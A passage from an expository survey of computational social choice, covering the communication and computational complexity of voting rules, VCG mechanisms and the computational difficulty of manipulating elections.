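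*The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) closed a gap that earlier work had left for instant runoff. The organiser first asks all n voters for their favourite option. After each elimination, only voters whose current favourite has just dropped out have to name another. When k options remain, the weakest has at most n/k supporters. With 20 options, summing n/k from k = 20 down to k = 3 gives at most about 2.1n further answers, so voters name at most about three options each on average. For m options, the number of bits grows as n(log m)², and de Panafieu and colleagues prove that no series of questions can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If preferences are single-peaked, the requirement falls to n log m.

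De Panafieu and colleagues argue that communication matters more in practice than computing time, because voters have to do the communicating themselves and can leave the computing to machines. That seems right for most decision aids, but their measure doesn't include the inconvenience of waiting. An unlucky voter with twenty options might have to answer 18 further questions, each after another round of counting.

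Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, treat the number of rounds as a separate burden. If voters and options are points in space and voters prefer nearer options, no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a winner whose total distance from the voters is less than three times the minimum. Plurality Veto achieves this factor of three. Each option starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing one point from their least favorite option that still has points, and the last option to lose all its points wins. Each voter sends only two names, but the number of turns equals the number of voters.

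Chen and colleagues shorten the process by holding small elections in parallel and then elections among their winners. With twenty options and three rounds, each voter names a favourite and then twice ranks at most five options. The guarantee weakens from a factor of three to a factor of five.

These procedures also give up anonymity, because voters take turns in the order of their identification numbers. Suppose there are two voters, one who prefers a and one who prefers b. Whoever goes first removes the other's favourite, so their own favourite wins, and swapping the ballots changes the result. Drawing the order at random would give both voters an equal chance of getting their favourite.

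### Rules that are hard to compute

Plurality and Borda require little computation beyond reading the ballots. The Kemeny rule, and two rules that look for the option closest to being a Condorcet winner, do most of their computation after the ballots have been read.

Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed one of them in 1876. An option's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring options on the ballots that would make it a Condorcet winner, and the option with the lowest score wins. In the nine-voter profile (four ballots abc, three bca and two cba), the Condorcet winner b scores 0. Option a scores 2, because moving it up two places on one bca ballot reverses its one-vote defeats by b and c. Option c scores 3.

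Peyton Young's rule, from 1977, removes ballots instead of changing them. The winner is the option that needs the fewest removals before it beats or ties every other option head-to-head. (Some authors require it to beat them all.) Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, show why this is awkward to compute. Six voters rank four options abcd, abcd, abdc, cadb, dbac and dbca. Option b loses to a by 4 to 2. Removing the first two ballots ties b with a, but b then loses to d by 3 to 1. Removing the first and fourth ballots instead leaves b tied with a and d and ahead of c. A removal can help an option against one rival and hurt it against another, and the number of combinations to try grows very quickly with the number of ballots.

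John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Dodgson winner is NP-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time method for finding the winner exists. Finding the winner is also NP-hard under the Kemeny-Young rule.

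Later work determined exactly how hard the problem is. Suppose a computer can submit one long list of questions, each asking whether some puzzle with easily checked solutions has a solution, and get all the answers at once. Theorists call this parallel access to NP. Such a computer could find a Dodgson winner by asking, for every option and every number k, whether k swaps are enough. Finding a winner under any of the three rules is complete for parallel access to NP, meaning that the task is as hard as anything such a computer can do in polynomial time. Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel (2003) proved this for Young's rule in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*.

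| Rule | Data to merge with 20 options | Finding the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 20 totals | one pass through the ballots |
| Borda | 20 totals | one pass through the ballots |
| Instant runoff | about 10.5 million counts, or the ballots | at most 19 eliminations |
| Kemeny | 190 tallies | NP-hard as m grows |
| Dodgson and Young | a count for each ranking cast | NP-hard as m grows |

### Why the difficulty comes from the options

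Once a computer has the 190 tallies for the Kemeny rule, finding the best ranking takes about as much work for a million voters as for a hundred, because extra voters only make the numbers in the tallies larger. The search is trivial with two voters, since either voter's ballot has the fewest possible disagreements. It is already NP-hard with four voters when the number of options is unlimited, as Xia and Zheng (2022) note in *Beyond the Worst Case*.

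If the number of options, m, is fixed, all three rules take time polynomial in the number of voters. For Dodgson and Young, this again depends on anonymity. There are at most m! different ballots, so an algorithm only has to find how many of each type to change or remove. However, m! grows so quickly that this result is little practical help beyond a few options.

Dodgson's rule has another problem with large numbers, which Rothe and colleagues illustrate with an example by Peter Fishburn. Seven voters rank eight options, and one option, c, loses to each of the other seven by 4 to 3. Making c a Condorcet winner takes one swap per rival, or 7 in all, while each of the others needs only 6, so c loses. If three towns each have these same seven ballots and pool them, c needs 14 swaps and every other option needs at least 15, so c wins, though it lost in every town. In a single town, c is half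 a vote short of a tie against each rival, but a swap moves a whole vote. Pooling reduces the effect of this rounding.

Fishburn repaired Dodgson's rule by imagining the electorate copied repeatedly and using the average number of swaps per copy. Rothe and colleagues prove that this version can be computed in polynomial time, because the computation can use fractions of a ballot. Young had proposed a similar repair for his own rule, which also makes it computable in polynomial time.

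### Easy cases, exact methods and approximations

NP-hardness concerns the worst-case profiles, and many real profiles are easy. The Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules all elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and with 20 options, 190 pairwise tallies are enough to find it. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in nearly all the political elections they examined, so the hard part of the computation would almost never have been needed there. It would be needed more often in small online polls with many options.

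Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show in *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* that all three rules also take polynomial time on single-peaked profiles, even when an even number of voters leads to ties. They also find that identifying a winner can be easier than computing its rivals' scores. If voters only approve or disapprove of each option, the most approved option loses to no other option and so wins under Young's rule, but computing how many voter removals another option needs is still NP-hard.

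When there is a cycle, a program can find a Kemeny ranking much faster than by checking every ranking. The options in the top places of a Kemeny ranking must be in the best possible order for those options. The program can therefore find the best order for every set of two options, then every set of three, and so on, trying each option in last place and reusing stored results. For twenty options this takes about 10.5 million short steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. For forty it takes about 22 trillion steps, and the program would have to store over a trillion results. The program can often split the problem first, because a group of options that all beat everything outside the group must come on top. The difficulty then depends more on the size of the largest group of options linked by cycles than on m.

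Approximation can also avoid the hard computation, but how well it works differs greatly among the three rules. For Kemeny, adopting the submitted ballot that disagrees least with the others gives at most twice the minimum number of disagreements, and other polynomial-time methods come within any chosen percentage of the minimum. Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues (2012), in *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections*, give two methods that overestimate a Dodgson score by a factor of at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1) for m options, or about 3.55 for twenty. They also prove that no approximation factor is achievable in polynomial time for Young's rule unless P equals NP, because even telling whether any group of voters would make a given option a Condorcet winner is NP-hard.

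A good approximation of the scores can still elect the wrong option. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to distinguish the sole Dodgson winner from an option near the bottom of the Dodgson ranking. They argue that an approximation is itself a voting rule and should be judged by its own properties. A designer who takes this view should announce the approximation as the rule before the vote, since a losing candidate could otherwise ask for the exact scores.

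Another approach is to ask how often hard profiles occur. If voters greatly outnumber options and all rankings are equally likely, a simple method nearly always finds the Dodgson score. For each rival, there are then usually enough ballots that place it directly above the option in question, so one swap gains one vote and the computer only has to add up the missing votes. (The overview of *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule* gives the condition the wrong way round, with many more options than voters.)

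Real voters don't rank options at random, so Xia and Zheng let an imaginary opponent choose a pattern of preferences for each voter and then add noise. In one model, the opponent can fix the top of each ballot, and the rest is in random order. Dodgson and Young remain hard to compute in this model, unless fast randomised methods exist for every problem in NP. In another model, voters rank mostly at random but follow the opponent's chosen ranking with a small probability. Kemeny is still hard to compute here, but Dodgson becomes easy. So noise alone doesn't ensure that these rules can handle many options, and which rule is easier to compute depends on the kind of noise.

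### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Proving that a problem is NP-hard rules out a polynomial-time method but doesn't show how slow the best method must be. For sharper estimates, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, though they may still be true. This applies to any lower limit on the time for finding an election winner that relied on the hypothesis.

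The Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules are still NP-hard, because the proofs don't depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating another problem into 3-SAT usually adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Fortnow gives the travelling salesman problem as an example.

Counting software is unaffected too. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the methods that practical solvers use.

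### Counting a random sample

Suppose millions of people rank ten options, and an organiser wants to know what share of voters prefers one option to the other in each of the 45 pairs. A random sample of about 11,400 ballots estimates all 45 shares to within 2 percentage points with 99% confidence.

The figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. If N is the sample size, the chance that a single share is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). The chance that at least one of 45 shares is off by more than ε is at most 45 times that bound, or 90e^(−2Nε²). Setting ε = 0.02 and this second bound to 0.01 gives N = ln(9,000)/0.0008, or about 11,400.

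This calculation does not depend on the size of the electorate, so the same sample size works for a city or a continent. The number of options matters only slightly, since twenty options, which form 190 pairs, need about 13,200 ballots. Precision matters more, since halving the margin of error to 1 point takes four times as many ballots.

With this sample, an option that beats every rival with more than 52% of the vote will, at 99% confidence, win at least half of the sampled ballots against each of them. The Kemeny ranking of the sample will also be close to the best one for the electorate. Each of the 45 shares is off by at most 0.02, so any ranking's average number of disagreements per voter is off by at most 0.9, and the chosen ranking averages at most 1.8 more than the best. But sampling can't settle a close race. One link in the Oakland school board cycle depended on 46 votes, and only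 a nearly complete count could have detected it.

Sampling gives all voters an equal chance of being counted instead of an equal vote, so before the draw the procedure is an anonymous lottery rule. After the draw, only the 11,400 sampled people have a vote. The rule is then no longer anonymous, because the winner may change if a sampled voter swaps ballots with an unsampled one. In an electorate of a million, each person has about one chance in 88 of being sampled. Random dictatorship is the extreme case, with a sample of one.

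Using so few bits requires randomness. Chen and colleagues prove that any deterministic procedure that guarantees a winner within a fixed factor of the best total distance needs a number of bits proportional to n, even with two options. Picking the winner from a single random ballot achieves a factor of three on average, though any particular draw can be far worse.

The calculation assumes a random sample. An organiser can come close to this by drawing from ballots already cast, but that saves only counting, which takes little time. Inviting a random group of people to vote spares everyone else the effort, but some of those invited won't reply, and their preferences may differ from those of the people who do. Sampling also doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because the organiser still has to apply some rule to the sampled ballots.

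### Infinitely many voters

Fishburn showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem fails when there are infinitely many voters, because a ranking rule can then meet all of Arrow's other conditions without a dictator.

A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all its members do. Arrow's conditions imply that the whole electorate is decisive, and that if we split a decisive group in two, exactly one part is decisive. Repeated splitting therefore ends at a single decisive person, the dictator, when there are finitely many voters, but it can go on forever without reaching a single person when there are infinitely many.

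The result is hardly more democratic. If we divide the electorate into a thousand equal parts, one of them is decisive, and the other 99.9% of voters can't overrule it. Since no finite group can affect the outcome, two voters can always swap ballots without changing it. In a finite electorate this would prove anonymity, but this rule isn't anonymous, because the outcome can reverse if everyone in a decisive half exchanges ballots with someone in the other half.

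Nobody could run such a rule on a computer either. The economist H. Reiju Mihara proved in 1997 that any computable rule satisfying Arrow's conditions has a dictator. For example, suppose a program reads ballots one at a time, everyone prefers x to y, and the program puts x above y after reading a million ballots. It would have given the same answer whatever the remaining voters wanted, so those million voters are decisive for x over y. Arrow's conditions make them decisive for every other pair too, and repeatedly splitting this finite group and keeping a decisive part leads to a single voter, who is the dictator.

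## Payments, and the conflict between truthfulness and fast computation

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only dictatorships are strategyproof when three or more options can win, but it covers only rules that just pick a winner. If voters can state their preferences in money and the rule can charge them, an anonymous rule can be strategyproof and choose the option with the highest total value. Economists usually call a strategyproof rule with payments truthful. The standard example is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973.

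### Charging voters for their effect on others

A town has the money to build either a park or a library. Ann values the park at 60, Ben values the library at 35 and Cy values it at 40. None of them cares about the other project. The VCG rule works in three steps:

1. Each voter reports a value for each option.
2. The option with the highest total wins. Here the library wins by 75 to 60.
3. Each voter pays the amount by which their presence lowers the total value that the others get.

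Without Ben, the park would win 60 to 40, and the others would get 60. With him, they get only Cy's 40, so Ben pays 60 − 40 = 20. Without Cy, the park would win 60 to 35, so Cy pays 60 − 35 = 25. Ann doesn't change the result and pays nothing.

Ben gains 35 − 20 = 15. If he reports any value above 20, the library still wins and he still pays 20, because his payment depends only on what Ann and Cy report. If he reports less than 20, the park wins and he gains nothing. Ann could win by reporting more than 75, but she would then pay 75 for a park worth 60 to her.

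The same argument works for any number of voters and options. A voter's net benefit is their own value for the winner, plus the others' reported value for it, minus an amount the voter can't affect. The rule picks the option with the highest reported total, so a voter who reports honestly gets the option with the highest net benefit for them.

This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that voters may have any preferences over outcomes. Here an outcome includes the payments, and the argument assumes that everyone prefers to pay less and values money the same whichever option wins.

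When voters may value the options in any way, the only truthful rules are VCG and versions of it that give fixed weights to voters or fixed bonuses to options. Kevin Roberts proved this in 1979, and *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) cites the theorem. Anonymity requires equal weights and neutrality excludes bonuses, so the only rule left is to choose the option with the highest total value.

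### What happens to the money

The town has collected 45. If it destroys the money, the voters end up with a total of 75 − 45 = 30, whereas building the park without collecting payments would have given Ann 60. If the town shares the money equally among the voters instead, Ben has a reason to lie. Each voter gets 15 back when everyone is honest. If Ben reports 21 instead of 35, the library still wins, but Cy's payment rises to 39 and each refund rises to almost 20.

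According to *On Optimal Linear Redistribution of VCG Payments in Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2008), Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no rule can be truthful, always choose the option with the highest total value and always return exactly what it collects.

Partial refunds are possible as long as a voter's refund doesn't depend on their own report. In a scheme by Ruggiero Cavallo, each of the n voters gets 1/n of the smallest total payment that could arise given the others' reports. If the town knows in advance who could want which project, Ben gets back 6.67, Cy 8.33 and Ann nothing, for a total of 15 out of the 45. If any voter might want either project, nobody gets anything back.

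Large groups can do better in theory. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) gives a rule for deciding whether to build one project of known cost. The rule is anonymous and truthful, never runs a deficit, and loses a share of the best total that shrinks to zero as the number of voters, n, grows. For arbitrary values, the best earlier guarantee approached half of the best total. For each voter, the rule estimates the total by replacing that voter's report with one of the others. It then estimates the error of that estimate, the error of the correction, and so on. But the loss shrinks only like 1/log log n, and log log n is about 2.6 for a million voters and 3.1 for eight billion. Dropping the anonymity requirement would not improve the worst case.

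### Coalitions and unequal wealth

VCG prevents one person from gaining by lying alone, but a group can still gain by lying together. Suppose Ann values the park at 60, and Ben and Cy each value the library at only 5. If Ben and Cy both claim 65, the library wins by 130 to 60. It would still win by 65 to 60 if either one were absent, so neither pays anything. Ann loses the 60 the park was worth to her, and Ben and Cy gain 10 between them.

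The rule is anonymous, because swapping two voters' reports swaps their payments and leaves the winner unchanged. But it measures preferences by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. Ann's 60 may be an hour's pay and Ben's 35 a day's pay, so Ben may need the library far more than Ann needs the park. Giving everyone the same number of tokens doesn't solve this for a single decision, because leftover tokens would be worthless and voters would have no reason to hold any back.

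Another approach replaces payments with checks on voters' reports. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) describes a rule that verifies some of these reports and gets within any chosen percentage of the maximum total welfare, while leaving voters almost nothing to gain by lying. To choose 10 projects out of 100 with a margin of 10%, several hundred checks are enough, however many people vote. But each check requires finding out what a project, such as a park, is really worth to the voter, and the rule is still slow to compute.

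### Why an approximate winner breaks the rule

VCG has to find the exact best option, then repeat the search for each voter who might owe a payment, leaving that voter out. This is easy with two projects, but a town that can afford 10 of 50 proposed projects has about 10 billion sets to choose from, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general. If the town instead uses a fast method that finds a good set, but not always the best one, and calculates the payments as before, voters have a reason to lie.

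Suppose a town will build playgrounds at two of three sites, a, b and c. Each of its six residents values having a playground nearby at 10, and a second one nearby adds nothing. Resident 1 lives near b, residents 2 and 3 near a and b, residents 4 and 5 near a and c, and resident 6 near c. The best choice is b and c, which serves everyone, for a total value of 60.

A greedy method adds one site at a time, always the one that raises the total most. It starts with a, which is worth 40, while b and c are worth 30 each. Then b and c would each add 10, and b wins the alphabetical tie-break. Resident 6 gets nothing and pays nothing. If she claims to value c at 30, the method picks c first and then b. She then gets a playground and still pays nothing, because the other five residents get a total of 50 either way.

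This lie improves the result for the town, but other lies can damage it. In an example by Nisan and Ronen, an auction sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values it at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better by bidding just below Bob. Bob would then want to bid below her, and Carol may end up with the item.

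Nisan and Ronen prove that, in auctions where bidders can want combinations of items, a reasonable allocation method with VCG payments is truthful only if it always finds the best allocation. They call a method reasonable if an item that only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder.

They also propose a fix in which voters submit their honest values along with suggestions for running the method on different inputs. The rule tries the suggestions and keeps the result with the highest total under the honest values. Resident 6 could report her honest value of 10 for c and suggest a run that uses 30 instead, and the town would find b and c without anyone lying. A voter would then have a reason to lie only if they knew of a useful lie that they couldn't submit as a suggestion.

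### Truthful, fast or good

VCG stays truthful if the rule finds the exact best option on a shorter list fixed in advance, because the argument for truthfulness holds for any such list. Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008), in *On the hardness of being truthful*, showed how much this restriction can reduce the value of the chosen option.

In the combinatorial public project problem, a group chooses exactly k of m projects for everyone, as a kibbutz does when it elects a committee. Each voter assigns a value to every set of projects. Adding a project never lowers a set's value, and it adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Values with such diminishing returns are called submodular.

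If we ignore incentives, the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. At each step, adding all k projects of the best set would close the gap between the current total and the best total, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy method picks a project that does at least as well. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

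A rule can be both fast and truthful if it chooses from a short, fixed list of outcomes. With 100 projects and k = 10, we can divide the projects into ten fixed bundles of ten, choose the bundle with the highest total value and charge VCG payments. The best possible set is worth no more than all 100 projects, which are worth no more than the sum of the ten bundles' values. So the best bundle is worth at least a tenth of the best set.

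| Method for choosing 10 of 100 projects | Truthful | Fast | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | no | yes | 65% |
| VCG over all sets | yes | no | 100% |
| VCG over ten fixed bundles | yes | yes | 10% |

Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that deterministic rules can't do much better than the last row. As m grows, no deterministic rule that is both truthful and fast can guarantee a loss factor of m^(1/2 − ε), for any fixed ε above zero, so every such rule loses a factor of roughly √m at some profiles. These are worst cases, and the best bundle will often be worth far more than a tenth of the best set.

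The bundles also make the rule non-neutral, since whoever draws them up decides which projects the town can build together. A neutral rule would have to list every set of k projects, which would again require exact optimisation over all those sets.

### The two versions of the theorem and their proof

The theorem has a communication version and a computational version. In the communication version, voters may have any submodular values, so a full report on 100 projects could require 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. Voters therefore have to answer questions instead of reporting all their values. A truthful rule that beats the √m barrier needs communication that grows exponentially with m, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

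In the computational version, voters' values have short descriptions, so voters can report them in full, and the difficulty is computing the result. This version needs an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. *Limitations of Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions* (Dughmi and Vondrák, 2011) assumes that at least one problem in NP has no fast randomised method. *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects* (Buchfuhrer, 2011) assumes that small circuits can't solve at least one problem in NP.

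The proof first shows that every truthful rule for two voters optimises exactly over a fixed list of sets, apart from weights and bonuses like those in Roberts's theorem.

It then shows that a good guarantee requires a very long list. Suppose a town chooses 100 of 10,000 projects, and the voters care only about 100 projects picked at random. The best set contains all 100, but each set on the list contains, on average, only one of them. Only an enormous list is likely to include a set that contains many of them.

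The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a result in combinatorics, shows that such a list must include every combination of projects from some smaller group. If the group were just a and b, the list would have a set with both, a set with a but not b, a set with b but not a, and a set with neither. For a list this long, the group has at least m^α projects, where α is a constant above zero. The rule therefore has to find the best choice among all subsets of this group, and that smaller problem is already NP-hard. In Buchfuhrer's version of the proof, the smaller problem includes finding the fewest junctions at which cameras could watch every street in a city.

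### What randomness can recover

Drawing at random from several truthful rules doesn't avoid the barrier. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (Dobzinski, 2010) proves this for rules that can access voters' values only through queries about what particular sets of projects are worth. The result holds even if the group may choose fewer than k projects.

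Under a weaker standard, honesty only has to maximise a voter's expected net benefit, as calculated before the draw. Dughmi's *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (2011) gives a fast rule that meets this standard and guarantees 63% of the best total on average, the same as the greedy method. The rule works for coverage values, where a set is worth the number of needs it meets, and for a somewhat wider class.

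The rule gives each project a probability, draws k times with replacement and builds every project drawn. It sets the probabilities to maximise the expected total value. Standard optimisation methods can find the exact maximum for these values, so the rule optimises exactly over a fixed range of lotteries, and VCG payments therefore keep voters honest. The chosen lottery is at least as good as one that gives each project in the best set a probability of 1/k, which would draw each of those projects at least once with a probability of more than 63%.

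In the playground example, the best lottery gives each site a probability of 1/3 in each of two draws. The expected total is about 47, compared with 50 for the greedy method if everyone is honest. But both draws pick the same site a third of the time, and the town then builds only one playground. Filling the empty place afterwards could give voters a reason to lie, because it would change the lotteries over which the rule optimises. Voters who dislike risk may also have a reason to lie, since honesty is best only on average.

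The permission to build fewer than k projects is essential. According to *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2012), under the same assumption about circuits, no fast rule of this kind guarantees any constant share of the best total for coverage values if the group must choose exactly k.

Dughmi and Vondrák show that the rule can't be extended to all submodular values either. If a rule is limited to a polynomial number of queries about the values of particular sets, its guaranteed share must shrink at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/m, even with a single voter.

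### Simpler preferences

Buchfuhrer, Schapira and Singer (2010) studied which kinds of preferences remove the conflict. The table below shows some of the detailed results from Buchfuhrer's thesis. The results in the last column are for deterministic rules that use VCG payments, and they depend on the assumption about circuits.

| How voters value a set of projects | Fast, ignoring incentives | Fast, with VCG payments |
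|---|---|---|
| They add up the values of its projects | exact | exact |
| Only their favourite project in it counts, and the number of voters is fixed | exact | exact |
| Only their favourite project in it counts, with any number of voters | 63% | about 1/√m |
| They add up the values to a cap, with two voters | as close to 100% as desired | about 1/√m |

The first row describes many practical cases. If projects neither replace nor support one another, the rule only has to total the values for each project and take the top k.

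The third row can be misleading, because other truthful rules can do better than VCG. Suppose each voter likes at most two projects and cares only whether at least one of them is built. Voters can name the projects they like, and the k projects with the most votes win. Nobody gains by lying or has to pay. The winners have at least as many votes as any other k projects, and no voter contributes more than two of those votes, so the number of satisfied voters is at least half the maximum. In the playground example, a and b win and satisfy five of the six residents. This rule is anonymous, strategyproof and fast, and it suits a decision aid much better than VCG does, provided that voters' preferences are this simple.

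When projects support one another, a good selection can be hard to compute even if voters are honest. Schapira and Singer (2008), in *Inapproximability of combinatorial public projects*, found that even slight departures from submodular values prevent fast methods from guaranteeing a constant share of the best total value.

### Newer results on auctions

Researchers have found it harder to prove similar gaps for auctions, where each bidder receives separate items. *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) proved the first gap for auctions with polynomial communication. For two bidders with a certain class of values, a method that ignores incentives guarantees 75% of the best possible total value, while truthful auctions can't guarantee more than about 74.6%.

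Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, finds larger gaps under strategyproofness, a stricter definition of truthfulness that requires honesty to be best whatever the other bidders do. In an auction with several rounds of questions, honest answers may be best only if the other bidders also answer in line with some possible set of values. A bidder who doesn't could reward one message and punish another, which may make it worthwhile for someone else to lie.

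The difference between strict and weaker truthfulness matters even where VCG is fast. For gross substitutes, a well-studied class of values, an auction can find the exact best allocation with polynomial communication and be truthful in the weaker sense. Qiu proves that deterministic auctions that are truthful in the strict sense, never pay bidders and never leave honest bidders worse off must fall short of the best allocation by a factor that grows at least as fast as the seventh root of m/log m. A decision aid that questions people in rounds could have the same weakness, which is a reason to prefer a single sealed ballot when people can state their preferences briefly.

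### Lies that are too hard to find

Buchfuhrer points out that the standard definitions require the rule to be fast, yet also require it to prevent lies that no voter could compute in a reasonable time. This imbalance helps explain how a single voter can make the problem hard. Buchfuhrer therefore studies rules that can use some of the voters' own computing ability. This makes some problems easier but leaves others as hard as before. With coverage values, for example, fast truthful rules can still do badly for two voters even when the problem for one voter is easy.

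## Computational hardness and large electorates as protection against manipulation

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under almost any voting rule, some voter can gain by lying at some profile of preferences. It doesn't establish whether that voter could find the lie, or how often such profiles occur. We can still hope that an ordinary anonymous rule is safe enough in practice, because a successful lie may be too hard to compute, and a single ballot almost never changes the result in a large electorate.

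### Finding a lie one place at a time

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) first proposed using computational difficulty as a defence against manipulation. They wanted rules that are "easy to use but hard to abuse". In their model, the manipulator knows every other ballot and asks whether any ballot she could cast would make a particular option win.

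With twenty options, a voter could cast 2.4 billion billion different ballots. For many rules, though, a simple greedy method needs at most 190 trials. It puts the chosen option first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without stopping the chosen one from winning. If no remaining option fits, the search stops.

For instance, the method finds Carla's lie in the earlier Borda example, where her true ranking is abcd and the two other voters both rank bacd. Putting a first on her ballot brings a's total to 7 points. The other voters give b 6 points, so b would have 8 if Carla ranked it second and would tie with a if she ranked it third. The method therefore puts c second, d third and b last.

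The method works for any rule that elects the option with the highest score, provided that ranking an option above more of its rivals never lowers its score, however the others are reordered. Plurality and Borda qualify, as does Copeland's rule, which scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses.

To see why the method always finds a successful lie if one exists, suppose it gets stuck although some ballot P would make the chosen option x win. Let u be the option that P ranks highest among those not yet placed. If u takes the next free place, every option below it is also below it in P, so its score is no higher than under P. Since x is at the top, its score is at least as high as under P. So x still beats u, which means the method could have placed u and was not stuck.

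### Rules that defeat the greedy method

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied second-order Copeland, a voting rule that breaks ties in Copeland's rule by adding up the Copeland scores of the rivals that each tied option defeats. Some chess tournaments break ties in a similar way. The greedy method fails for this rule because the order of options further down the ballot can affect the result. If x has beaten y but not z, ranking y above z can help x, even if x's place on the ballot stays the same.

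Finding the winner under this rule is easy, but Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful lie is NP-hard. They built elections in which the manipulator has to solve a logic puzzle. Solving it means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause contains three statements, such as "X is true" or "Y is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds.

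In the election, every statement and every clause is an option. The manipulator's ballot breaks a head-to-head tie between the two opposite statements about each variable, and the losing statement counts as true. Each clause beats the three statements it contains, and it catches up with the manipulator's favourite only if all three win their ties. Her favourite therefore wins alone exactly when every clause contains a true statement. With 50 variables, she can break the ties in about a million billion ways.

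Instant runoff is also NP-hard to manipulate. According to *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved this in 1991 for the single transferable vote, which is the same procedure when there is one seat to fill. Moving one option up a ballot can change which option drops out first, and this can change every later round.

Designers can also deliberately make manipulation computationally hard. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) describes a preliminary round that pairs off the options and advances only the majority winner of each pair. Adding this round often makes an easily manipulated rule hard to manipulate, and a Condorcet winner that the original rule would elect still wins. But the pairing can determine which other options survive, so whoever chooses it gains some power over the result.

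### Why worst-case hardness gives little protection

These proofs apply only when the number of options is large. With five options there are only 120 possible ballots, and a short program can try all of them under any rule whose winner is easy to find. Instant runoff isn't much safer with twenty options. Brandt and colleagues report a method by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang that finds every option a single voter could make win. With n voters and m options, its running time grows with n × 1.62^m, and for twenty options 1.62^m is only about 15,500. The computer scientist Toby Walsh found that the method often finished quickly even with hundreds of options.

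Manipulation is computationally harder for coalitions than for single voters, at least in theory. Under Borda, one voter can use the greedy method, but planning two voters' ballots together is NP-hard. But a variant of the greedy method needs at most one voter more than the smallest coalition that could succeed.

Anonymity also makes it easier for a coalition to compute a manipulation when there are few options. Since it doesn't matter which member casts which ballot, ten voters ranking three options have only 3,003 combinations of ballots to check instead of about 60 million. If votes have different weights, this shortcut no longer works, and manipulation can be NP-hard with just three options.

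Unequal voting weights can make manipulation computationally hard under the veto rule, which elects the option with the fewest last places. Suppose the options are a, b and c, and shareholders with 10, 8, 6 and 4 votes want a to win. Other shareholders with 13 votes have put a last, so the four must give b and c at least 14 last places each. They have 28 votes in total, so they must split into two groups of 14, which they can do as 10 + 4 and 8 + 6. If they had 10, 8, 8 and 2 votes, no equal split would exist. Dividing a long list of large numbers into two groups with equal sums is a standard NP-hard problem, although it is easy when the numbers are small. A designer who wants voters to count equally can't use this source of hardness, because it depends on unequal weights.

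Bartholdi and colleagues anticipated the main objection by admitting that they had proved only worst-case hardness. They compared their aim with cryptography, where a code has to be hard to break nearly every time. They also accepted that real elections might be too small for the difficulty to matter, and that good rules of thumb for finding profitable lies would weaken the protection. In their defence, they pointed out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is also a worst-case result, since it doesn't establish how many profiles allow a profitable lie.

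### How many profiles allow a profitable lie

Later theorems quantify this, assuming that all profiles are equally likely. Their bounds depend on a rule's distance from non-manipulability, ε, which is the smallest share of profiles at which the winner would have to change to make the rule non-manipulable. If a rule elects Ana's favourite at 99% of profiles, for instance, ε is at most 0.01. For plurality with three options and many voters, ε is at least about a third, because a non-manipulable rule either follows one voter or lets only two options win, and both kinds disagree with plurality on at least about a third of profiles.

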